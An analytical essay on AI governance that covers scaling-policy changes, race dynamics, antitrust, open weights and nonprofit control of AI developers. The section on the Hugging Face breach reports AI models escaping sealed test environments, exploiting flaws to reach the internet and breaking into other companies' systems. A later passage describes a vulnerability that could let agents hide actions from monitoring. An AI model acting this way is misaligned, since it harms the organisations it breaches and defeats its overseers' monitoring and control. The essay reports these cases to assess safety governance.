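Anthropic removed the unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's other reasons were that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. But it also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic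 no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and it needs time to match their precautions. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is just behind, which is when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

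Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy is strong evidence that a company's own rules are weak protection against competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge before it had to keep it, since by its own account the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such commitments by AI companies as worthless. The old policy did produce safeguards, so the latter view goes too far. But Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider can block them.

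### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. Two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke out of a sealed test environment, used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, and entered Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. According to Nolan, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

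This was a serious failure of containment and monitoring. It is weaker evidence that commercial pressure caused the checks to fail, because nothing in OpenAI's disclosure suggests that a manager overruled a safety team to meet a deadline. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into other organisations during tests, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. A university running the same test on the same models might have made the same mistake.

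Google's handling of its own case fits the premise better. KTVU reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

The companies' conduct after the breach is the best evidence in their favor. OpenAI deactivated the research system and paused some of its training. In August it gave the length of that pause as two weeks. In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns.

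Internal objections haven't always had this much influence, or at least outsiders couldn't always hear them. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising their concerns publicly, The Hill reported.

Anthropic's November delay may be the most impressive of these decisions because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. The company moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on the resulting "costly delays". The February policy allowed Anthropic to continue if a careless rival was close behind, so the company may have done more here than it had promised.

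These decisions disprove the strong version of the premise, that internal checks always give way. They also show that a company can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. They are much weaker evidence about whether a company could accept a delay of a year, or one that would let a rival take the lead permanently.

The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after using teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its sealed environments and fixing the flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review from earlier in the year that had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the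 fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Although outsiders have some reason to believe that internal checks can work, they have no good way to know whether the checks are working in a given month.

### Whether anything else would do better

Adding competitors to reduce the power of a few firms may make the race worse. In the model's simplest case, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%. Real developers differ from the teams in the model, but anyone who wants to break up a frontier developer to improve safety has to explain why the new firms wouldn't hurry more.

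Having fewer firms would not necessarily be safe. A monopolist has no rival, so waiting might cost it $6 billion instead of $20 billion. But if it still bears only $5 billion of the harm, it will launch anyway.

Government control would replace shareholders with officials, who answer to voters in a democracy. But a government already has an army, a police force and the power to keep secrets. If it also owned the most capable AI, no company could act as a counterweight. The American restrictions of 2026 had few rules, so they offer little reassurance about how officials would use such power.

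Governments also race one another. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Enmity, in the model's sense, is probably higher between two hostile states than between Google and OpenAI. Removing the profit motive could therefore leave the race as dangerous as before, or more so.

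Many critics want a less drastic change that would keep the firms in business but put them under outside limits. In September 2026 the state legislators Alex Bores of New York, Daniel Didech of Illinois and Scott Wiener of California called on developers to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, which third parties would verify, according to a press release from the California State Senate. They want it to work alongside legislation. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that the best way to implement its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

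The race model helps explain why this could work, although Armstrong and his colleagues didn't include a regulator in it. When five teams choose s = 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80%. If an outside body enforced a minimum of s = 0.9, every team would still want to go lower, but none could, so they would all stay at 0.9 and the risk would fall to 10%. This wouldn't require changing who owns the teams or how many there are.

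A minimum has to cover every developer close to the front, because one outside the agreement could still win the race with s = 0.2. American developers and officials worry that China would gain if the United States slowed down alone. An agreement among competitors to slow down also raises antitrust problems, as Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledged.

Some alternatives to the present arrangement might therefore be worse, including a larger number of firms or a state monopoly. Enforced limits on all the leading developers look better, provided that an outside inspector can measure how careful each developer is and keep its technical progress confidential. In some versions of the race model, teams take more risks once they know how capable their rivals are, so a report that reassured the public about a developer's safeguards could do harm if it also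 revealed to competitors how close that developer was to its next model.

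## Competition law, open models and public computing

Governments can reduce a few firms' control of AI without taking them over. They can enforce competition law, leave developers free to publish open-weight models, or pay for computing that no AI company controls. Competition law mainly affects sales and inputs. Open weights affect who can run and change a model, and public computing could make researchers less dependent on the companies they study. None of these gives the public much say over the risks a developer takes.

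### What competition law can reach

A competition authority can block a merger or order a dominant firm to stop shutting out rivals. It generally can't act against a company merely for being large, or for releasing a dangerous model.

A seller can shut out rivals by tying, which means making buyers of one product take another as well. Suppose a cloud company wants 10,000 chips from a dominant supplier and needs networking equipment to connect them. The supplier's equipment costs $100 million and a rival's equally good equipment costs $80 million, so the cloud company would normally buy from the rival. But the supplier offers to deliver the chips six months sooner to anyone who also buys its equipment. If each month of waiting costs the cloud company $10 million, it will pay the extra $20 million to save $60 million, and the rival will lose the sale despite its lower price.

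The US Department of Justice has explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a start-up, in 2025. The wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and may still end without a lawsuit.

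Partnerships are harder to fit into merger law, because a cloud company can gain influence over a developer without buying it. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their deals with one another. The resulting staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes "circular spending", in which a developer spends much of a cloud company's investment on that company's cloud services. Google had reportedly invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic had also agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years.

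At least one contract went further and stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own until it was available on its partner's cloud. The cloud companies could also see sensitive technical and financial information while building competing models. Leaving a partner was slow. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of chip time but couldn't commit to long contracts.

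Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said in an FTC press release that the study showed how such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Her fellow commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak disagreed, supporting publication but advising readers to skip the section on possible effects or read it with "tremendous skepticism" (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Their caution is reasonable, because the staff said they had not analysed the effect on competition, and their company documents stop in September 2024. The study is good evidence of what the contracts allowed, but much weaker evidence that they kept anyone out of the market. OpenAI has since agreed to use Amazon's chips, so its dependence on Microsoft was at least not permanent.

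Britain's Competition and Markets Authority identified an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, but had taken no formal action against the web as a whole, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). It did examine individual deals. In 2024 it treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger, then cleared it. In 2025 it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for merger review because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become outright control.

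Small deals can escape merger review. Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently, was worth about $700 million but fell below the EU's turnover threshold. The European Commission reviewed it only because Italy's competition authority referred it, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia faces EU antitrust scrutiny over planned acquisition of AI startup Run*. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, over the objections of civil-society groups who wanted an in-depth investigation, according to ARTICLE 19's *European Commission*. Nvidia still challenged the referral in court. Reviews of such deals may become more common, since nine EU countries can already call in mergers below their usual thresholds and another 12 are due to get that power, according to the news service MLex.

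Authorities became somewhat more active in 2026. The European Commission imposed interim measures on Meta in its first abuse-of-dominance case centred on AI, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). American agencies cleared or declined to challenge a series of large technology deals, but signalled interest in deals that combine hiring with licensing. Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged the agencies to block or reverse any such deals that break antitrust law.

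### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face hosts more than three million open-weight models, and 18 million developers use it, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026).

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would miss most of the problem here because the main concern is a chipmaker buying a distributor, not two chipmakers merging. Suppose a hospital chooses a model on Hugging Face and clicks a button to run it. If the default settings work best on Nvidia's chips, the hospital will probably use them, even if AMD's would have been cheaper. Nvidia promised that developers would not have to use its chips and that Hugging Face would continue to support other hardware. If Hugging Face's engineers began fixing problems on AMD's chips a little more slowly, that would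 be much harder to prove than an outright ban on AMD.

By late October the Justice Department had asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals, NDTV reported. European regulators also have a reason to review the deal, since about half of Hugging Face's employees work in Paris, according to Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026). The sale was still pending in mid-November, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (2026).

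Competition law has produced plenty of information about the AI industry but few binding limits on it. That may be because many of the deals were harmless, or because authorities have to show harm to competition, which can take years to appear.

### What a downloader gets

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the finished parameters. They can run the model offline, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and use the same version for as long as they like. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that members of an online forum for people who run models themselves value all three. Downloaders can also fine-tune the model, usually subject to a licence.

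Researchers typically can't see a model's training data or repeat its training. Without the data, a researcher who finds that a model gives bad medical advice may be unable to trace the cause, and can't be sure that the model wasn't trained on the test questions.

Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. That is too much for a laptop, but it fits on a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the same eight chips would take about 57 years to train it.

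People who download an open model depend on someone else to build the next one, and that developer may decide not to release it. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models but withheld those of Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, though it has not given up open releases altogether.

### How far behind open models are

The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4 three days after Kimi K2.6 came out.

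Those scores are uncertain, and the ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. *How far behind are open models* found the gap to be almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. This may be because developers tune models to the public tests. But the private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly.

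The lag also differs by skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in cybersecurity. Among released models, the evidence points to a lag of months.

### Whether openness spreads power

Supporters of open weights think that a lag this short weakens the leading firms. If a company raises its prices too far, customers can switch to a slightly older model and run it themselves or pay a cheaper host. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists lower barriers to entry and a larger role for outsiders in evaluating and governing AI as benefits of open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) makes a similar case for poorer countries, where organisations that cannot train a model can adapt a small one to run on an ordinary server.

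Critics reply that openness doesn't end dependence on a few companies. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, argue that people wrongly apply ideas from open-source software to AI. A volunteer with a laptop can often rebuild an open-source program from its published code and release a competing version. Building a competing successor to an open model takes more than its parameters. It also requires large amounts of data, labour and computing, most of which the same few companies control. Those companies may benefit from openness, because every download creates some demand for chips or cloud services.

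*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If so, open models were far from replacing the leaders. With the other 20% of usage and 5% of revenue, they earned about a fifth as much per unit of use as closed models. Some of that difference probably reflects savings for customers, so revenue alone understates the importance of open models.

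Widder and co-authors are right about inputs, because anyone who downloads a model that runs on Nvidia's chips still depends on Nvidia. Their argument is less persuasive about everyday control. A hospital that runs its own model doesn't have to accept a price rise, a sudden change in the model's behaviour or a supplier's decision to cut it off. This makes the hospital more independent, even if it has no influence over what developers build next.

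### The misuse objection

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and they can remove the safeguards with further training. Nobody can recall the copies, so a decision to publish is much harder to reverse than a decision to sell access.

The usual reply is to count only the marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do. Suppose a criminal has a 2% chance of carrying out a certain attack with existing tools and a 2.5% chance with a newly released model. The marginal risk is half a percentage point. According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers who reviewed the benefits and risks of open models in 2024 found little evidence of marginal risk for the most commonly cited kinds of misuse. That finding may not hold for models that are much better at breaking into computers.

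Small marginal risks can also add up. If ten developers in turn each add half a percentage point to the criminal's chance, each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference, but the chance has risen from 2% to 7%. A sensible limit has to account for the total risk as well as the latest increase.

### Public computing

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that universities need only enough computing power to test companies' claims and develop alternatives without depending on the firms they are evaluating.

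Existing programmes only partly meet that standard. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Contributors included Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that researchers might want to examine. A federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster but did not fund its construction.

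Europe has spent more on public computing. Its AI factories combine public supercomputers with data and technical help for researchers and start-ups. The EU and its member states planned to invest about €10 billion (roughly $11.6 billion) in these factories and their supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expected to invest that much about every six days in 2026.

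Public supercomputers can train a respectable model. Swiss public institutions released Apertus in September 2025 after training it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, and the training data contained about 15 trillion tokens. The developers published the parameters, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data, so outsiders can study far more of Apertus than of most open-weight models.

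A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Apertus. The other figures below are Epoch AI's estimates, and those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. The times assume the same chip speed as before, with nobody else using the machine.

| Model | Training operations | Time on 10,000 chips |
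|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 17 days |
| Apertus (70 billion) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 18 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6 months |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4 years |

A cluster the size of Alps could therefore train a useful model in under a month, but would take years to repeat the largest of these runs. Chips explain only part of the gap between public and private models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used slightly less training compute than Apertus but came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, while Apertus was well behind the leading models at its release. The Swiss team behind Apertus had other priorities, including openness and coverage of many languages. A government that wanted to match Moonshot would also have to pay for experienced staff, better data and extensive post-training.

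Public computing looks more promising for scrutiny. The same 10,000 chips could run 1,250 copies of a trillion-parameter model at eight chips each, enough for hundreds of university groups to test models or try out safeguards. The groups would still need access to the closed models. A public machine built with Nvidia chips would also do little to reduce dependence on Nvidia.

Publicly funded developers also have to decide whether to release their models. Anyone could download BLOOM, a large language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* says that a group that pools its computing but keeps the model closed has shared the work without sharing the power. If a model is dangerous enough, though, keeping its parameters private might be the responsible choice.

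### Spreading capability without spreading danger

In July 2026, 25 companies including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face urged the US government not to place undue limits on open-weight models. According to Mint, they wrote that downloadable models widen access, encourage competition and give businesses more control. A model can have all these benefits and also be very good at attacking hospitals. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls the equalising potential of open weights and their security risks "inseparable", because the same parameters make both possible.

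Spreading control of AI more widely conflicts with preventing misuse when the models are dangerous, but the conflict is fairly small elsewhere. Banning companies from tying chip sales to networking equipment does not give anyone dangerous capabilities, and neither does a public cluster that helps students study old models. Most open-weight models are probably too weak to add much to the danger. A government could support all of these while restricting publication of the few models that cross a serious threshold of dangerous capability in biology or cybersecurity.

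Under that compromise, the restricted models would also be the most capable and valuable, so the firms that hold them would keep the advantage that critics most want to reduce. A government could let researchers use such a model on a public computer without giving them the parameters, but whoever ran the computer could refuse access to critics as well as criminals.

With a lag of about four months, a company that withholds a dangerous capability may give the world only about that long to prepare, unless other developers hold back too. That time could still be very useful if hospitals and software companies use it to fix their systems. If they don't, the company will have given up some openness for very little safety.

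## Nonprofit control and the sharing of gains

Competition law, open models and public computing leave a frontier developer free to put profit first. Supporters of nonprofit control want people who don't share in the profit to make the final decisions. Other reformers care more about who gets the money than who decides, and would spread it through taxes, shares or promised donations.

### Why people trust nonprofits

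A nonprofit can earn more than it spends, but it has to save the surplus or spend it on its purpose, not pay it to owners. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, argued in 1980 that this rule makes nonprofits useful where buyers can't see what they are paying for. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) describes his idea, known as contract failure, as the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist.

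*Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives famine relief as one example. A donor in Ohio can't easily check whether food reached a village abroad. A relief company's owner could send half the food and keep the rest of the money. A nonprofit's manager couldn't take that money as profit, and so has less reason to cheat.

AI safety seems to fit this theory, since customers can't tell whether a developer skipped a test. But the manager of a nonprofit laboratory may still want a bigger budget, or want to be first. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) disputes the theory more generally, finding that nonprofits are not usually more trustworthy than companies. The theory also offers little insight into a nonprofit that controls a company with outside investors, because the investors and any staff who own shares can still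 get rich.

### Building, controlling and owning

A nonprofit can build AI itself and fund the work with donations, as OpenAI did at first. It can control a company that builds AI, usually by choosing the directors. Or it can hold shares in such a company, which brings in money but gives it no control if the other shareholders can outvote it.

A public benefit corporation does not need a nonprofit. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are registered, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. According to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), directors have no guidance from the statute or the courts on how to do this when the three conflict. If another month of testing would cost shareholders $1 billion, the directors could probably defend either running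 the tests or skipping them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public.

Nonprofit control is easier when nobody else has money at stake. The Mozilla Foundation owns all of the company that makes the Firefox browser, so the company has no outside investors. A foundation also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which has outside investors, but the foundation's aims mostly agree with theirs. At OpenAI, the nonprofit might have to wipe out most of the value of investors' stakes to carry out its mission.

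### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that it would develop AI to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk and others pledged $1 billion, but the directors soon decided that donations wouldn't cover their plans. In 2019 they moved the staff and the work into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest. According to Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that.

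The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary and apparently had no duty to make money for its investors. The company told investors to think of their stake "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft later committed up to $13 billion.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft learned of the decision only moments beforehand. Within days Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, and about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman. A manager told the directors that they couldn't have a duty to let the company die, and one director replied that destroying it could be consistent with the mission.

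The board gave in on 22 November. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except Adam D'Angelo agreed to leave, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

The directors had all the legal power they needed. But most of OpenAI's value came from its staff, who could leave, and its main funder was ready to hire them. No rule about who appoints the board would have changed that.

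The episode is weaker evidence about whether a nonprofit board could stop a dangerous model. Some directors reportedly worried that Altman was rushing products out, but the board never told staff about a specific danger that justified firing him. If it had blocked one release and published test results showing why, more employees might have taken its side.

Fried and Reiter warn that boards with a mission and no accountability to investors can cause "double trouble" by harming investors and setting back their own cause. One of their two examples is OpenAI, where Sutskever and other researchers known for their concern about safety later left to start competing companies. The other is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors decided in 2021 to end sales in Israel. The company's owner, Unilever, responded by giving the Israeli licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream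 there permanently.

That is a real risk, but two cases can't show how common it is. The Ben & Jerry's directors had previously settled their disputes with Unilever in private for about two decades, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved under an ordinary board.

### The 2025 restructuring and the lawsuits

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control and become a large minority shareholder. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit control. It needed their approval because they supervise charities in those states.

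The version they accepted that October removed the cap but left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in charge. The company's new charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. OpenAI also agreed to use charitable assets for their intended purpose and to stay in California, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

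On paper, the safety rule is much stronger than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation. Directors who delay a model for safety reasons don't have to show that shareholders will benefit. But they still have to decide that the delay is a question of safety, and nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal. The second director from outside the company's board, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding one. If the company's board approved a risky launch unanimously, the Foundation could overrule it only if at least four of the nine shared directors changed their minds.

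Two lawsuits have since challenged OpenAI's conduct. In one, Musk claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors testified that Altman had misled them. In May 2026 the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. He said he would appeal, according to Mediafax's *Elon Musk anunță că face apel după ce pierde procesul*.

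California then sued the Foundation and the company over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. These claims are unproven, but if they are true, the Foundation's control did not prevent a serious lapse nine months after it agreed to put safety first.

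### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic added its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The five trustees own no stock in the company, and the trust's special share pays nothing, so they gain nothing from a higher share price. They can't dismiss CEO Dario Amodei directly. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, their power comes from electing and removing directors.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is not quite secure. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three directors by itself, and other shareholders elect three, with the founders holding most of the votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that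 the committee's members include Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister.

Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model for three months and the founders want to release it. If each side's three directors vote as expected, the seventh decides. The trustees could win the vote, but they can't guarantee it, because they need the committee's agreement to replace a seventh director who sides with the founders.

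The founders could also try to get rid of the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority of shareholder votes. Unless the founders' 50.1% counts towards that majority, they would need employees or investors to join them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) reports that, under the original design, a large enough majority of stockholders could override the trust. The listing terms therefore protect the trustees better against impatient investors but make them more dependent on the founders.

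Jesse Fried, co-author of the paper on Ben & Jerry's, says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally altering how the company is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). That seems right as long as the founders and trustees agree. Any one founder could block the trust's dissolution, but a majority of the seven decides how to vote their special share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

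As of December 2026, the two companies compare as follows:

| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Its own directors | Its own trustees |
| Company directors it appoints | All | Three alone, and one with the nominating committee's consent |
| Who could remove its power | Not the investors | All seven founders, with a majority of shareholder votes |
| Financial stake in the company | Large | None |

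The listing also gave Anthropic's staff much more to lose. According to NPR, its 5,300 employees together hold about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. The typical employee has less, since early staff own far more than recent recruits. A 10% fall in the share price would cut the average holding by $4.4 million. Employees got Altman reinstated just by credibly threatening to leave, and Anthropic's trustees would face the same threat if staff thought a delay was foolish. The money might instead make employees more independent, because someone with millions can afford to resign over a dangerous launch.

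Altman said in September that OpenAI had delayed its listing, so its staff will have to wait for a public market in their shares.

### Has any of this restrained commercial pressure?

OpenAI's nonprofit used its power over investors dramatically only once, when it fired Altman, and it had to reinstate him within a week. State attorneys general later kept the nonprofit in control, which they could do only because OpenAI had begun as a charity.

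Nonprofit status did restrain OpenAI, though the restraint came largely from outside. Unlike an ordinary company, OpenAI could not change its structure without consulting officials who protect charitable assets. This gives the public some influence over OpenAI, but that influence depends on two state officials who have many other duties and may be replaced at the next election.

Anthropic's trust has a shorter record. Trust-appointed directors became a majority of the board only on 14 April 2026, according to a company announcement that Ewan Kingston quoted in a forum discussion of the trust. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge seven weeks earlier, so the trust's directors could not have blocked that change on their own. They had a majority when the company delayed its next model in November, but Amodei and the other founders appear to have wanted the delay anyway.

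Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, for several months. He added that they felt they were ahead of their competitors at the time. A better test would be a delay that the trustees demanded and the founders opposed while a close rival was ready to exploit it, but no such case has occurred publicly.

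Even a brave board can only control its own company. Fried and Reiter expect competitors without such boards to rush into whatever business a cautious firm gives up. In the earlier $20 billion example, a nonprofit board might wait and bear the cost, but the public wouldn't get the full $80 billion benefit if another developer released a similar model the next week.

### Sharing the money

A developer could share its gains widely and still decide alone which risks to take. Payments give little protection to someone who mainly fears an escaped AI agent, though they may matter much more to someone who fears losing their job to AI.

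Taxes are the most obvious method, because a legislature can impose them on every developer without their consent. If a firm made $100 billion in annual profit, an extra 10% tax on it would raise $10 billion, or about $29 for each of 340 million Americans. But developers can become enormously valuable before they report much profit. The Irish Times reports that investors expect Anthropic to burn hundreds of billions of dollars in its first two years as a public company. A tax on profits might collect very little during that time.

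A public stake avoids this problem, since shares can gain value while the company is losing money. The government could hold 10% of each large developer and pay the proceeds to residents as an annual dividend, much as Alaska does with income from its oil fund. The stake would also give the government a reason to want launches to go ahead. In the $20 billion example, a 10% owner loses $2 billion if the firm waits. That is far less than the $100 billion of harm averted, but the loss would appear in the budget and the harm might never happen. Nonvoting shares would at least keep officials from using the stake to run the company.

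At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI reportedly reached in November, each 1% that the OpenAI Foundation owns is worth $12.5 billion. This money could pay for a great deal of medical research, but it also creates a conflict of interest. If delaying a launch for safety reasons cut the company's value by 10%, a foundation with a 20% stake would have $25 billion less to give away, and its directors might sincerely believe that launching was the charitable choice.

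Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, according to HeadTopics. At a company valuation of $1.3 trillion, 5% of the stock would be worth $65 billion. NPR puts each founder's stake above $20 billion, so the founders' promise could add more than $110 billion. Anthropic and its founders would still decide where the money goes.

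### The windfall clause

Most of these gifts depend on what a company is worth today. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract for the case in which AI makes one firm extremely rich. The firm would agree in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe*, O'Keefe puts the threshold at 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

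The promise could work like income tax, with higher rates for higher profits. For example, a firm might give away nothing on profits up to 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $120 trillion a year, a firm whose profits equal 2% of it earns $2.4 trillion. The firm would give away 20% of the $1.2 trillion above the 1% threshold, which is $240 billion, or a tenth of its profit.

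No AI developer is close to this threshold. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion comes to about $68 billion a year. Even if all of that were profit, it would have to grow almost eighteenfold before the firm owed anything. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree. By then, the firm might also have enough political influence to resist paying.

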